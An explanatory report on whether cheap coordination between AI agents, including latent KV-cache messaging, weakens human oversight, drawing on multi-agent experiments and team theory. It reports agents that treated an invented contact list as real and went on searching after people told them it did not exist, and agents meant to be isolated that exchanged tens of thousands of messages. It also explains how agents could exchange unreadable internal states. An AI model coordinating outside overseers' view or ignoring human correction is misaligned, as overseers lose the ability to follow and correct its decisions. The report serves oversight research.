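# Does cheap coordination between AI agents make them harder to oversee?

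## What is the worry about agents that coordinate cheaply?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that plans, uses tools and responds to the results over many steps. Agents can pass information to one another much faster than people can write or talk. People follow what an organisation does largely through its reports, meetings and approvals, many of which exist because people need time and words to work together. Agents need less of both, so some researchers and policy writers worry that they will make decisions in ways nobody can follow.

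In an invented example, a factory wants a spare pump that costs as much as a car. Maintenance has to explain why the old one won't last, finance has to find the money, and purchasing has to choose a supplier. This takes people a week or two and produces a dozen emails, a signed form, and a meeting where someone from finance asks whether a repair would do. A manager who reviews the purchase months later can read the emails and ask the people who were at the meeting. If each department used an agent instead, the maintenance agent could write a failure estimate to a shared database, the finance agent could release the funds, and the purchasing agent could compare quotes and place the order, all within a minute. The manager might then find only the order.

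The human half of the example is realistic. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a case of predictive maintenance, in which software warns staff that a part may be about to fail. Staff have to meet to decide how seriously to take a warning and who should join the repair, and they have to document the background for the next shift. Decisions such as ordering an expensive part in advance go through this process. The agents' half is a guess at what the technology allows, and it leaves out precautions that a careful firm would add. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes something like an early version of it at one site, where engineers' tasks are moving from person-to-person messages to fixed locations on GitLab, a platform for software teams. AI assistants read the tasks there and act on them directly. Engineers have also begun to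 send each other packaged procedures for the assistants in cases where they would once have written to a colleague. These observations come from a single site and include no measurements so far, so they are evidence that the shift can happen but not of how common it is.

### Networks, channels and two kinds of cost

Several agents form an agent network when what each one does depends on what it learns from the others. Ten agents working on ten unconnected jobs are not a network. A channel is any route by which one agent's information reaches another. Channels include messages, shared files, protocol calls (structured requests from one program to another), internal model states that one agent hands to the next, and visible actions such as price changes.

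*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a case that shows why the definition has to be so wide. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, another agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. An overseer who watched only the chat would have missed the file's role in spreading the error.

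Oversight is people's ability to learn what a system is deciding, and why, in time to correct it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when an action is irreversible. If the manager reads a perfect record of the pump order after the pump has arrived, the record helps to settle who was responsible, but the manager can undo the order only if the supplier takes returns.

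Communication also has two costs, which can change independently. The sending cost is the money, time or computation it takes to compose and transmit a message. The reading cost is what it takes the receiver, human or machine, to read and understand it. Herbert Simon, the economist and organisation theorist, drew the distinction in a 1971 essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2015): "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient." Simon's example, which Caulfield (2018) reproduces in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the people reading the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the extra volume.

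In Simon's foreign office, only people read the messages, whereas an agent's message often goes to another agent, which can also read it with little effort. So the network can work smoothly while the people in charge fall behind, and the work itself may give them no sign of this.

A message is readable if a competent person can understand it without special decoding tools, but it may still go unread. In a United Nations briefing on the organisation's mandates in August 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports in the previous year and that one in five drew fewer than 1,000 downloads. He added that downloading a report does not necessarily mean reading it.

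### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the worry runs like this.

1. People write reports, hold meetings and seek approvals partly in order to coordinate. Purchasing cannot act on what maintenance knows until somebody in maintenance puts it into words.
2. Managers, auditors and other overseers use the same documents for a purpose of their own, which is to find out what the organisation decided and why.
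3. Agents can coordinate without those documents.
4. Documents that the work no longer needs may cease to appear, and overseers then lose a source of information that came to them as a by-product.

The word "partly" in the first step matters because some records exist for oversight. According to Guterres, more than half of all UN mandates now require reports, so many of those 1,100 documents exist because someone who oversees the work demanded them. Easier coordination gives nobody a reason to drop these. The signature on the pump form may be another example, since finance departments ask for signatures to control spending. The argument applies to the rest, such as the email thread and the awkward question about a repair, which no rule required as records.

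The last step can also be challenged, because an organisation can deliberately produce the records it used to get as a by-product of its work. *Relic* (2026), a design for organisations made up of agents, includes a "secretary" agent that compresses the state of the work into updates and decision requests for the human member. These may be easier to follow than any email thread, but mistakes in them may be harder to notice. When maintenance misdescribes a pump in an email, purchasing orders the wrong pump and somebody complains, which exposes the mistake. If the other agents do not rely on the secretary's summary, a mistake in it does not affect their work and can remain until a person happens to check.

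### Three claims, and one against them

Statements of the worry tend to combine several separate problems. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva mention within a few pages that agents interact without human intervention, that their methods are hard to observe, and that two AI systems reportedly developed a language that people mostly could not understand. Three claims are worth testing separately.

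The channel claim is that agents will make decisions through channels people cannot read. If the maintenance agent sends the finance agent a block of internal numbers instead of a sentence, even a diligent manager cannot tell what it means. Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts beyond what humans can read as one way agents differ from a human workforce.

According to the attention claim, agents' messages may stay in plain English and still become too numerous for the people who are supposed to follow them. Well before language models, Van Zandt (2004) argued in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* that human receivers become the main bottleneck as the costs of generating and transmitting information fall. Van Zandt also examined ways of making messages more expensive to send, which shift the work of screening to the senders, who know what the messages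 contain. By the same logic, making messages easier to send removes a filter that nobody designed, because an engineer who has to write a memo leaves out whatever isn't worth the effort. Even a single agent produces a lot to follow. Mitchell and colleagues list its written reasoning, the tools it selects, its plans and its exchanges with other modules, all of which are dense, fast, and spread over components that can change or disappear.

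The checkpoint claim is about meetings and approvals, where work waits until a person agrees. It could be true even if people read every message, because they might read it after the order has gone out. A checkpoint can also remain in place but provide little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

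Keeping these claims separate is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Requiring agents to write to each other in English would address the channel claim but not the attention claim. Adding approvals would restore checkpoints, but it would also give more to read to people who may already have stopped reading.

The logging claim, as it may be called, counters all three: agents could make organisations easier to oversee than they have ever been. The paper trail of the human purchase is less complete than it looks. Finance may have agreed to the pump over lunch, before the meeting, and the supplier may be somebody's old colleague. The thread contains only what people chose to put in writing, and the phone calls left no record. A firm cannot log all such informal contact between people, but it can log its agents' messages, file changes and tool calls, each with a time and the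 agent's identity. Reid and colleagues class such a log as a foundation for other controls. They also recommend that agents hand work over in fixed forms with named fields, which gives the firm a natural place to attach the log and makes an empty field immediately visible.

Models can read the log, too. Simon held that a new unit reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks". A monitoring model that reads ten thousand messages and gives the manager half a page meets that condition, and a committee secretary could not do the same at that volume. On this view, the drop in effort that leads agents to send so many messages also makes it practical to have a model read them all, and the manager gets a fuller account of the pump than any thread or meeting would have supplied.

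### What evidence would bear on them

Testing the channel claim means finding out how much of what agents send each other is readable, and whether that share falls as models improve. The readable text also has to match what the agents do. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers completed jobs, asking them to reconstruct what happened and why, and recording how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. A poor score would not prove the channel claim by itself, because reviewers can also fail when the messages are in plain English but scattered across the logs of forty agents.

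The attention claim can be tested more cleanly. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the items people review, then comparing how many they catch under the normal load with how many they catch when they have ample time. The claim gains support if the gap widens as traffic grows, and is weakened if the gap stays the same or closes once a monitoring model sorts the items first.

Counting approvals would be a poor test of the checkpoint claim. According to Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, cited by CFA UK, new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Someone who counted only approvals would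 conclude that oversight falls as users gain experience, even though interruptions rise. The better measure is how often a person learned of a decision in time to change it.

The logging claim depends on whether logs cover the channels agents actually use, including unplanned ones, and whether a monitor finds what a well-informed person would want to know. A fair baseline is what managers used to learn from human colleagues, including about their informal deals, but few organisations have ever measured that.

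Direct evidence is scarce. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no validated measures of oversight for several agents at once have been published, so the tests above remain proposals. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside software development. In July, however, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Much of the relevant evidence therefore has to come from human firms and markets where communication costs fell. How far that evidence applies to agents is uncertain. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents face the same problems of dividing and coordinating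 work as human organisations, but that social ties do not sustain agents' working habits as they do people's.

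## How cheap is coordination between AI agents?

AI agents can send messages faster and more cheaply than people can. The maintenance agent in the pump example could write its failure estimate in seconds, probably for less than a cent. The worry about oversight is based on the assumption that coordination is also much cheaper for agents than for people. But a message only helps if the agent that receives it does something better as a result, and in experiments this often doesn't happen. Teams of agents repeat each other's work, make conflicting changes, and overlook facts that one member had all along.

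### How agents pass text to one another

Agents typically communicate in text, and designers connect them in a few standard ways. In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides up a job, sends each worker agent its part and combines the results. The workers may never contact each other. In other systems, agents write to each other directly or leave files, code and forum posts for others to find. Microsoft's agent toolkit (2026) lets developers run agents in sequence or all at once, hand a task from one agent to the next, or put several in a group chat.

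Agents from different makers also need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mainly connects an agent to tools and data, such as a database of spare parts, but agents can also communicate through it when one writes to the database and another reads from it. Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents directly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a standard form. Other agents can read the card and give that agent work without a person arranging the handover. For example, a purchasing agent could find a supplier's agent this way and ask for a quote.

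Google launched A2A in April 2025, IBM merged its own protocol into it that August, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. A month later the protocol had more than 150 supporting organisations and was in production use in several industries, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The number of supporters is a poor guide to how much traffic the protocol carries. A2A also covers only part of what an overseer might want to see. The purchasing agent's owner can keep a copy of the request and the quote. But the Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A does not describe what the supplier's agent does inside its own process, so the owner can't use it to see how that agent arrived at the price.

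### What teams of agents gain and lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations, and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computation budget. In the "independent" team, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers together. The "centralised" team had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked it. In the "decentralised" team, all the agents debated, and the "hybrid" team had an orchestrator as well as some direct contact between workers.

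The table gives the single agent's success rate and the best and worst changes that Kim and colleagues report for teams, relative to that rate.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
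| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, but results differed between tasks. The Minecraft tasks show how dividing a job can add unnecessary work. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall, in three turns. An orchestrator split the same job among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The first two were unnecessary because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Financial analysis can be divided more usefully, since one agent can follow regulatory news while another reads company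 filings and a third works out the effect on operations.

Teams also took many more turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged about 7, the independent team 11, the decentralised team 26, the centralised team 28 and the hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures in which the number of turns grows with team size to the power of about 1.7, so going from five agents to ten would roughly triple the number of turns. They tested at most nine agents, so the curve may not hold for hundreds.

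Agents used some of the extra turns on misunderstandings, in which they misread messages, clashed over who should do what, or worked from different versions of the facts. Kim and colleagues put the rate of such failures at 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating. But an orchestrator did help agents remember what had already been established. They failed to use it in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with a baseline of 16 to 25 per cent.

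Adding agents usually made results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern is general, better models will give firms less reason to use teams on any given job, although firms will presumably also give those models harder jobs. The evidence for the pattern is mixed. It held for 94 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but the statistical term for it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Giving teams and single agents the same computing budget made the comparison fair, but it also meant that every message used computation that could have gone into reasoning. A firm with money to spare could give its team a larger budget.

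The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with newer models and much larger teams. In the first experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new. With the model Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

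That comes to roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the separate agents. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only at the core code of each project, where the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. About half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. The swarm's advantage was that its members could choose where to look, build tools for themselves and specialise. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a firm that cared about security would have reason to run both.

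When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't set back the others, but when they build a large program, one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic therefore asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and measured what share of their proposed changes ended up in the shared program. That share fell as teams grew, steeply for the older models. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them, often because the proposals conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by each keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes accepted. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

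Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool their knowledge by talking. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four members knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the model Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models between 17 and 36 per cent. Sending messages took the agents almost no effort, so the effort of communicating cannot explain the failure. As in human groups, discussion tended to settle on what everybody already knew. Mythos 5 did much better than the other models, which suggests that this weakness may not last.

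### Tokens, money and the temptation to talk

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because each newcomer has to communicate with everyone else. AI agents appear to have a similar problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of agents used to develop applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that size total token use grew faster than the team.

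Agents don't necessarily limit their messages on their own. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) simulated software teams in which a chat message took 3 minutes, an email 9 minutes plus drafting, and a meeting 30 minutes. On the most complex task, agents that could ignore these delays spent 14.6 hours communicating and finished in 28 hours. Agents that took the delays into account spent 7 hours communicating and finished in just under 25. Agents that never communicated took 33.5 hours. The exact hours mean little, because the researchers chose both the delays and the rule by which better understanding speeds up work. But agents that could ignore the delays spent about twice as long communicating, whether they ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o. Anyone who has to follow such a team also has to read the extra messages.

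Money is becoming less of a restraint on coordination between AI agents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. It also cites other researchers' estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one set of competition maths problems to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At any of these rates, firms will soon have little financial reason to keep agents' discussions short.

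Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of an agent's messages, but also of the rest of its work. Anthropic observes that for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". By contrast, a human team will hold an hour's meeting to avoid a month of misdirected work. An agent that can write a piece of software for about the price of describing it has much less reason to settle the plan first, since it can build the software and rebuild it if somebody objects. Some planning meetings might therefore disappear because redoing the work has become cheaper, even if discussion has not. This applies less to physical purchases such as pumps, which suppliers may not take back.

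Coordination between agents still takes time. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) timed three agents as they read material and wrote reports on it for a fourth. Agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, took a median of 73 seconds to produce the three reports. People would need hours, but this is slow for software. Much of the time is spent writing, because a model produces a message one token at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might avoid this delay by sharing internal states directly, which could change how well large teams perform.

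### How a KV cache becomes a message

In latent communication, agents pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. Several kinds of state can be used, but the KV cache has attracted the most interest because of how language models process text.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key is somewhat like the label on a folder, and the value is like the papers inside. To process the current token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the stored keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so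 the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. This cache contains everything about the earlier text that the model uses to write the next word.

When agents communicate in text, the sender turns its state into words, and the receiver then processes those words to build keys and values of its own. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, describe how to leave out the words when both agents run the same model:

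1. The sender processes its prompt and works on the task, which leaves it with a cache covering everything it has read and written.
2. The receiver processes its own instructions and so has a short cache of its own.
3. At every layer, the system attaches the sender's keys and values to the end of the receiver's.
4. The system renumbers the sender's entries. Keys encode each token's position in the text, so if the receiver's instructions take up 200 tokens, the sender's first entry has to become number 201.
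5. The receiver starts writing, and its queries now range over both caches, much as if it had read the sender's text itself.

This works because a model's next word depends on the stored keys and values, not on the words that produced them. It requires the two agents to have the same parameters, the numbers set during training. Two separately trained models may represent the same sentence differently. A number that helps one model identify the subject of a sentence may have another use in the other model, or none. Their caches can also differ in shape, for instance because one model has more layers.

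Even closely related models can perform poorly when they use each other's caches. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) swapped caches between Qwen3 models that differ in size but have caches of the same shape. On a multiple-choice science test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 91 per cent with its own cache and 39 per cent with the 4-billion model's cache. The reverse swap lowered the smaller model's score only from 87 to 83 per cent. Swapping caches between the two smallest models led to answers no better than guesses. Khare avoided this problem without any training by blending the two caches number by number. A roughly equal blend raised the 4-billion model's score to 92 per cent. Both models had already read the question, so this result shows that a second reading of the same text can help, but not that one model can pass new information to another.

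Models with less in common need a translator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, built one out of small neural networks. Their system strips the position information from the sender's keys, matches each layer of the receiver with a layer at a similar depth in the sender, translates the keys and values, and adds position information back in the receiver's format. They trained it first to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have built from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer questions. Each translator works in only one direction between one pair of models, so ten different models would need 90 translators for each to be able to write to every other.

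### How much a latent message can hold

Advocates of latent communication often point to its capacity. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or just under 17, bits. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Liu (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, and notes that the state can include the alternatives a model considered and how likely it found each one, information that is lost when the model chooses a single word.

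However, raw capacity overstates how much useful information the receiver gets. Most of the possible patterns of 4,096 numbers never occur in a working model, and the receiver may not respond to small differences between those that do. A model computes its cache by fixed rules from the tokens it has processed, so another copy of the model could rebuild the entire cache from the same text. If the model has processed 1,000 tokens, the cache can give that copy at most 17,000 bits of information, however many numbers it contains. A cache can therefore hold more information than a short summary of what the sender read, but never more than the full text. Its advantage over the full text is that the receiver doesn't have to process the text again.

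The price of that advantage is size. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads in each (parallel sets of keys and values), and 128 numbers to a head. It stores both keys and values, at two bytes a number:

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 kilobytes, for every token.

The token itself fits into three bytes, so its cache is more than 40,000 times as large. The figure for a real model is similar: Rossi and colleagues give 144 kilobytes a token for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. For a 10,000-token report, the text takes up about 30 kilobytes and the cache in the worked example about 1.3 gigabytes. That cache would take about three thousandths of a second to send over the fast links between processors in one server, but 35 seconds over good office Wi-Fi, by which time the receiver could have read the text. A latent message saves computation but uses more bandwidth, so it suits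 agents in the same data centre much better than agents in different companies.

Sending a complete cache also fills up the receiver's working memory. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia each and had them pass their findings to a fourth. When the three sent their complete caches, the fourth had too little room left to write an answer on any of the tasks. Splitting up the reading didn't help, because the fourth agent still had to hold all of it.

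### What latent messages have achieved

Passing caches instead of text saves time fairly consistently. In Khare's tests, a small model began its answer 12 times sooner when it received a cache than when it had to wait for a larger model to write it a one-sentence hint. It finished in only about a third less time, because it still had to write the answer itself. Jin and colleagues report that teams passing caches used roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens and time that teams passing text did, though still 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent. They also mixed 25 irrelevant sentences into half-finished solutions to maths problems. Agents that received this material as a cache went on to solve 77 per cent of the problems, compared with 40 per cent for agents that received it as text.

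Rossi and colleagues dealt with the overflowing memory by having each sender pass on only the parts of its material that received the most attention from the receiver's question. With Qwen3-8B and 50 tasks running at once, agents that discarded three quarters of the material this way gave 55 per cent correct answers in a median of 192 seconds. Agents that wrote reports gave 41 per cent in 612 seconds. But the comparison is partly between quoting and summarising, because much of what the senders passed on was a selection of passages from the articles. The system can also send these passages as ordinary tokens, which take up far less space and which anyone can read, so agents that quote their sources in plain text may get some of the same gain.

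Claims about accuracy need more care, because the latent systems have sometimes had advantages apart from the channel. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, a receiver that saw only the translated cache beat one that saw both the question and a text message. It did so on two sets of maths problems and one of science questions, with about a fifth of the estimated computation. But the researchers had trained the translator on questions of the same kinds. A separate comparison, in which both kinds of receiver saw the question, included three tests from outside the training material. Text did better on one of them for all six pairs of models and on another for five of the six, while the translated caches did better on the third.

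A receiver may do better after getting a cache without using the information in it, because extra keys and values change the receiver's computation whatever they represent, and the change might happen to help. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by swapping caches. It mainly studied LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model work in sequence and each passes its whole cache to the next. The developers of LatentMAS had reported average accuracy gains of 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points over text and a fourfold increase in speed, and credited the accuracy gains to "latent thoughts" passing between the agents.

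The audit gave the receiver the right cache, one from a different question, one filled with zeros, or one filled with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real ones. The cache from a different question is the important control because it is as well formed as the right one. If the receiver does equally well with either, the content cannot be what helps.

In the first set of tests, the receiver had to say which invented words went together, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel", but only the sender saw the list of four pairs. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen an irrelevant list, the receiver got about a quarter right, as it would by guessing among four options. With a cache from the wrong question, it did worse than guessing, at 11 per cent, because it mostly gave the answer that fitted the wrong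 list, so it was evidently using what it received. Four other models gave similar results, though one reached only about 85 per cent with the right cache.

The results were different on standard tests of school maths, science and medical questions, which the receiver could read for itself. On the maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 per cent with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of model and test, covering three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage of the right cache stayed within 2.8 points, the gain claimed for LatentMAS. Only one combination showed a clear advantage, of 1.5 points. For a model from another family, Cheng and colleagues found no advantage but could not rule one out with the same confidence. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question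 lowered it by only 0.4, so a test that used only zeros would have wrongly suggested that the message mattered.

Cheng and colleagues then ran the invented-word test on two other published systems. With KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, receivers answered correctly 32 per cent of the time when given the right cache and 23 per cent when given the wrong one. With Cache-to-Cache, which translates between different models, they scored 23 per cent either way, so the test detected no transfer of the sender's facts. When the researchers put the list directly into the receiver's prompt as text, receivers got at least 498 of 500 right in both systems. Cheng and colleagues included this condition to check that the task was solvable, and they do not treat it as a comparison between text and caches. Still, the result suggests that text can convey facts this simple with almost no loss.

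The audit weakens the claim that agents reason better together when they communicate without words, since most of the evidence for it comes from tests of the second kind. It strengthens the claim that caches can carry facts, which is more relevant to organisations. Maintenance knows why the old pump is failing and finance does not, so the finance agent is in the same position as the receiver in the test with invented words. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, the private facts were artificial, and Cheng and colleagues tested each outside system in only one configuration. Larger models might gain more from latent messages, or might do just as well with text.

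### Research systems or products?

Latent messaging between agents seems to be confined to research for now. All the latent systems described here are research systems, and Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July 2026, compares eighteen methods from papers and preprints. None of these studies reports a commercial product whose agents send one another latent messages. AI companies do reuse caches commercially, for example to avoid processing the same long prompt twice, but people can still read the text, and Liu treats this reuse as separate from sending a message.

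The absence of known products is only modest evidence about what companies do internally. Latent communication requires access to the inside of both models, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. A company that runs many copies of its own model has that access, along with the fast connections that make sending large caches practical. Liu expects latent messages to do best in such settings, where agents work closely together on intermediate steps that no user needs to see, and expects text to remain in use between organisations and wherever people have to check the work. In that case, the purchasing agent would still ask the supplier's agent for quotes in text. But if the maintenance, finance and purchasing agents were copies of one model on the firm's own servers, they could settle the matter among themselves in a form that nobody at the firm could read without special tools.

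## What does team theory predict when communication gets cheaper?

Whether agents should share what they know depends on the resources sharing takes and on how much it improves their actions. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, explains how to compare the two in a team, which it defines as a group whose members have one goal but control different actions and hold different information. Because team members have no motive to hide anything, the theory can show whether easier communication would leave an overseer worse informed even if every agent were perfectly loyal.

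### States, observations, rules and one payoff

In a team problem, the state, s, is everything that affects the outcome but the team doesn't control, such as how worn the old pump is and how much of the budget is left. Each member i observes only part of the state, ηᵢ(s). The list of these observations, η, is the information structure, which specifies who knows what when each decision is made. Each member chooses an action by applying a decision rule, δᵢ, to what it knows. All members receive the same payoff, u, which depends on the state and everyone's actions.

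The designer of the team looks for the rules that give the highest expected payoff under a given information structure. A new channel changes that structure, and its value is the best expected payoff with the channel minus the best expected payoff without it. The channel is worth adding if its value exceeds its cost. Groves and Radner (1972) measured the value of communication this way in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*. They suggested imagining a systems engineer who programs a set of computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, to run a group of factories. Their model may therefore fit AI agents better than it fits managers.

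Free information can't make an ideal team worse off, because its members could always ignore it. But a team may not find the best rules for its members to follow. The obvious method is to improve one member's rule at a time, holding the others fixed, but this can end with rules that can only be improved by changing several at once. For example, two agents might exchange files in an old format when a new one would serve both of them better. If either switched alone, the other couldn't open its files, so neither has a reason to switch first.

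Radner's *Team Decision Problems*, which began as a 1955 working paper with Marschak and appeared in a journal in 1962, gives conditions that rule this out. Ui's *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (2008) restates the result. The payoff must be smooth and concave in the actions, which means that a compromise between two sets of actions never does worse than the average of their payoffs. The expected payoff must also have a finite upper limit, and a technical condition must keep the averages finite when the rules change slightly. Under these conditions, if no member can improve the expected payoff by changing only its own rule, the team's rules are the best possible. File formats fail the concavity condition because there is no compromise between them.

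If the payoff is also quadratic, with fixed coefficients, and the observations follow a joint normal distribution, there is exactly one best set of rules, and each member's action is a linear function of what it observes. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general case, without such assumptions, to be NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every team.

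### Two agents and two budgets

The following example is invented and does not come from the literature. Two agents set the maintenance budgets of two plants. Agent 1 observes x1, the amount by which the first plant's needs are above or below normal, and agent 2 observes x2 for the second plant. The two amounts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents choose budgets a1 and a2, also measured from the normal level, and the firm's loss is

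(a1 − x1)² + (a2 − x2)² + k(a1 − a2)².

The first two terms are the cost of giving a plant more or less than it needs. The third is the cost of unequal budgets, which cause trouble because the plants share a repair crew. The number k sets how serious that trouble is.

If the agents can't communicate, agent 1 can't tell whether x2 is high or low, so it expects a2 to average 0. Its best choice is a1 = x1/(1 + k), and agent 2 follows the same rule with x2. The loss is convex, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules gives a lower expected loss. The expected loss is 2k/(1 + k).

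If the agents tell each other what they observed, the best budgets are

a1 = ((1 + k)x1 + kx2)/(1 + 2k) and a2 = (kx1 + (1 + k)x2)/(1 + 2k),

and the expected loss is 2k/(1 + 2k). With k = 1, it falls from 1 to 2/3. Suppose the first plant needs 1.5 more than usual and the second needs nothing extra. Agents that can't communicate choose 0.75 and 0, for a loss of 1.125. Agents that can communicate choose 1 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.75, because agent 2 raises its own budget to stay closer to the first plant's.

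Sharing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1/3. Each of the two messages contributes half of the benefit, so agent 1 should write to agent 2 only if the message costs less than 1/6. For any k, the benefit of sharing is 2k²/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)), which is zero when the budgets don't need to match and approaches 1 as matching them becomes all that matters.

### What an overseer can work out

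An overseer might want to know x1, for example to check whether the first plant really needed the money. Before seeing anything, the overseer's uncertainty about x1, measured as a variance, is 1. The table shows how much of it remains when k = 1.

| What the overseer sees | Agents don't communicate | Agents communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports of x1 and x2 | no reports | 0 |
| Both budgets, and knows the agents' rules | 0 | 0 |
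| Only the first budget, and knows the rules | 0 | 1/5 |
| Only the total of the two budgets | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total reveals x1 + x2 but not how much came from each plant, so half the uncertainty remains. Someone who sees both budgets and knows the rules can recover both observations, since x1 = 2a1 − a2. In the case above, that gives the correct value, 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The third row shows that coordination can make oversight harder however readable the messages are. When agent 1 works alone, its budget depends only on x1, so its supervisor can work backwards from the budget to x1. When agent 1 also uses agent 2's observation, its budget combines the two, and a supervisor responsible for one plant can no longer separate them.

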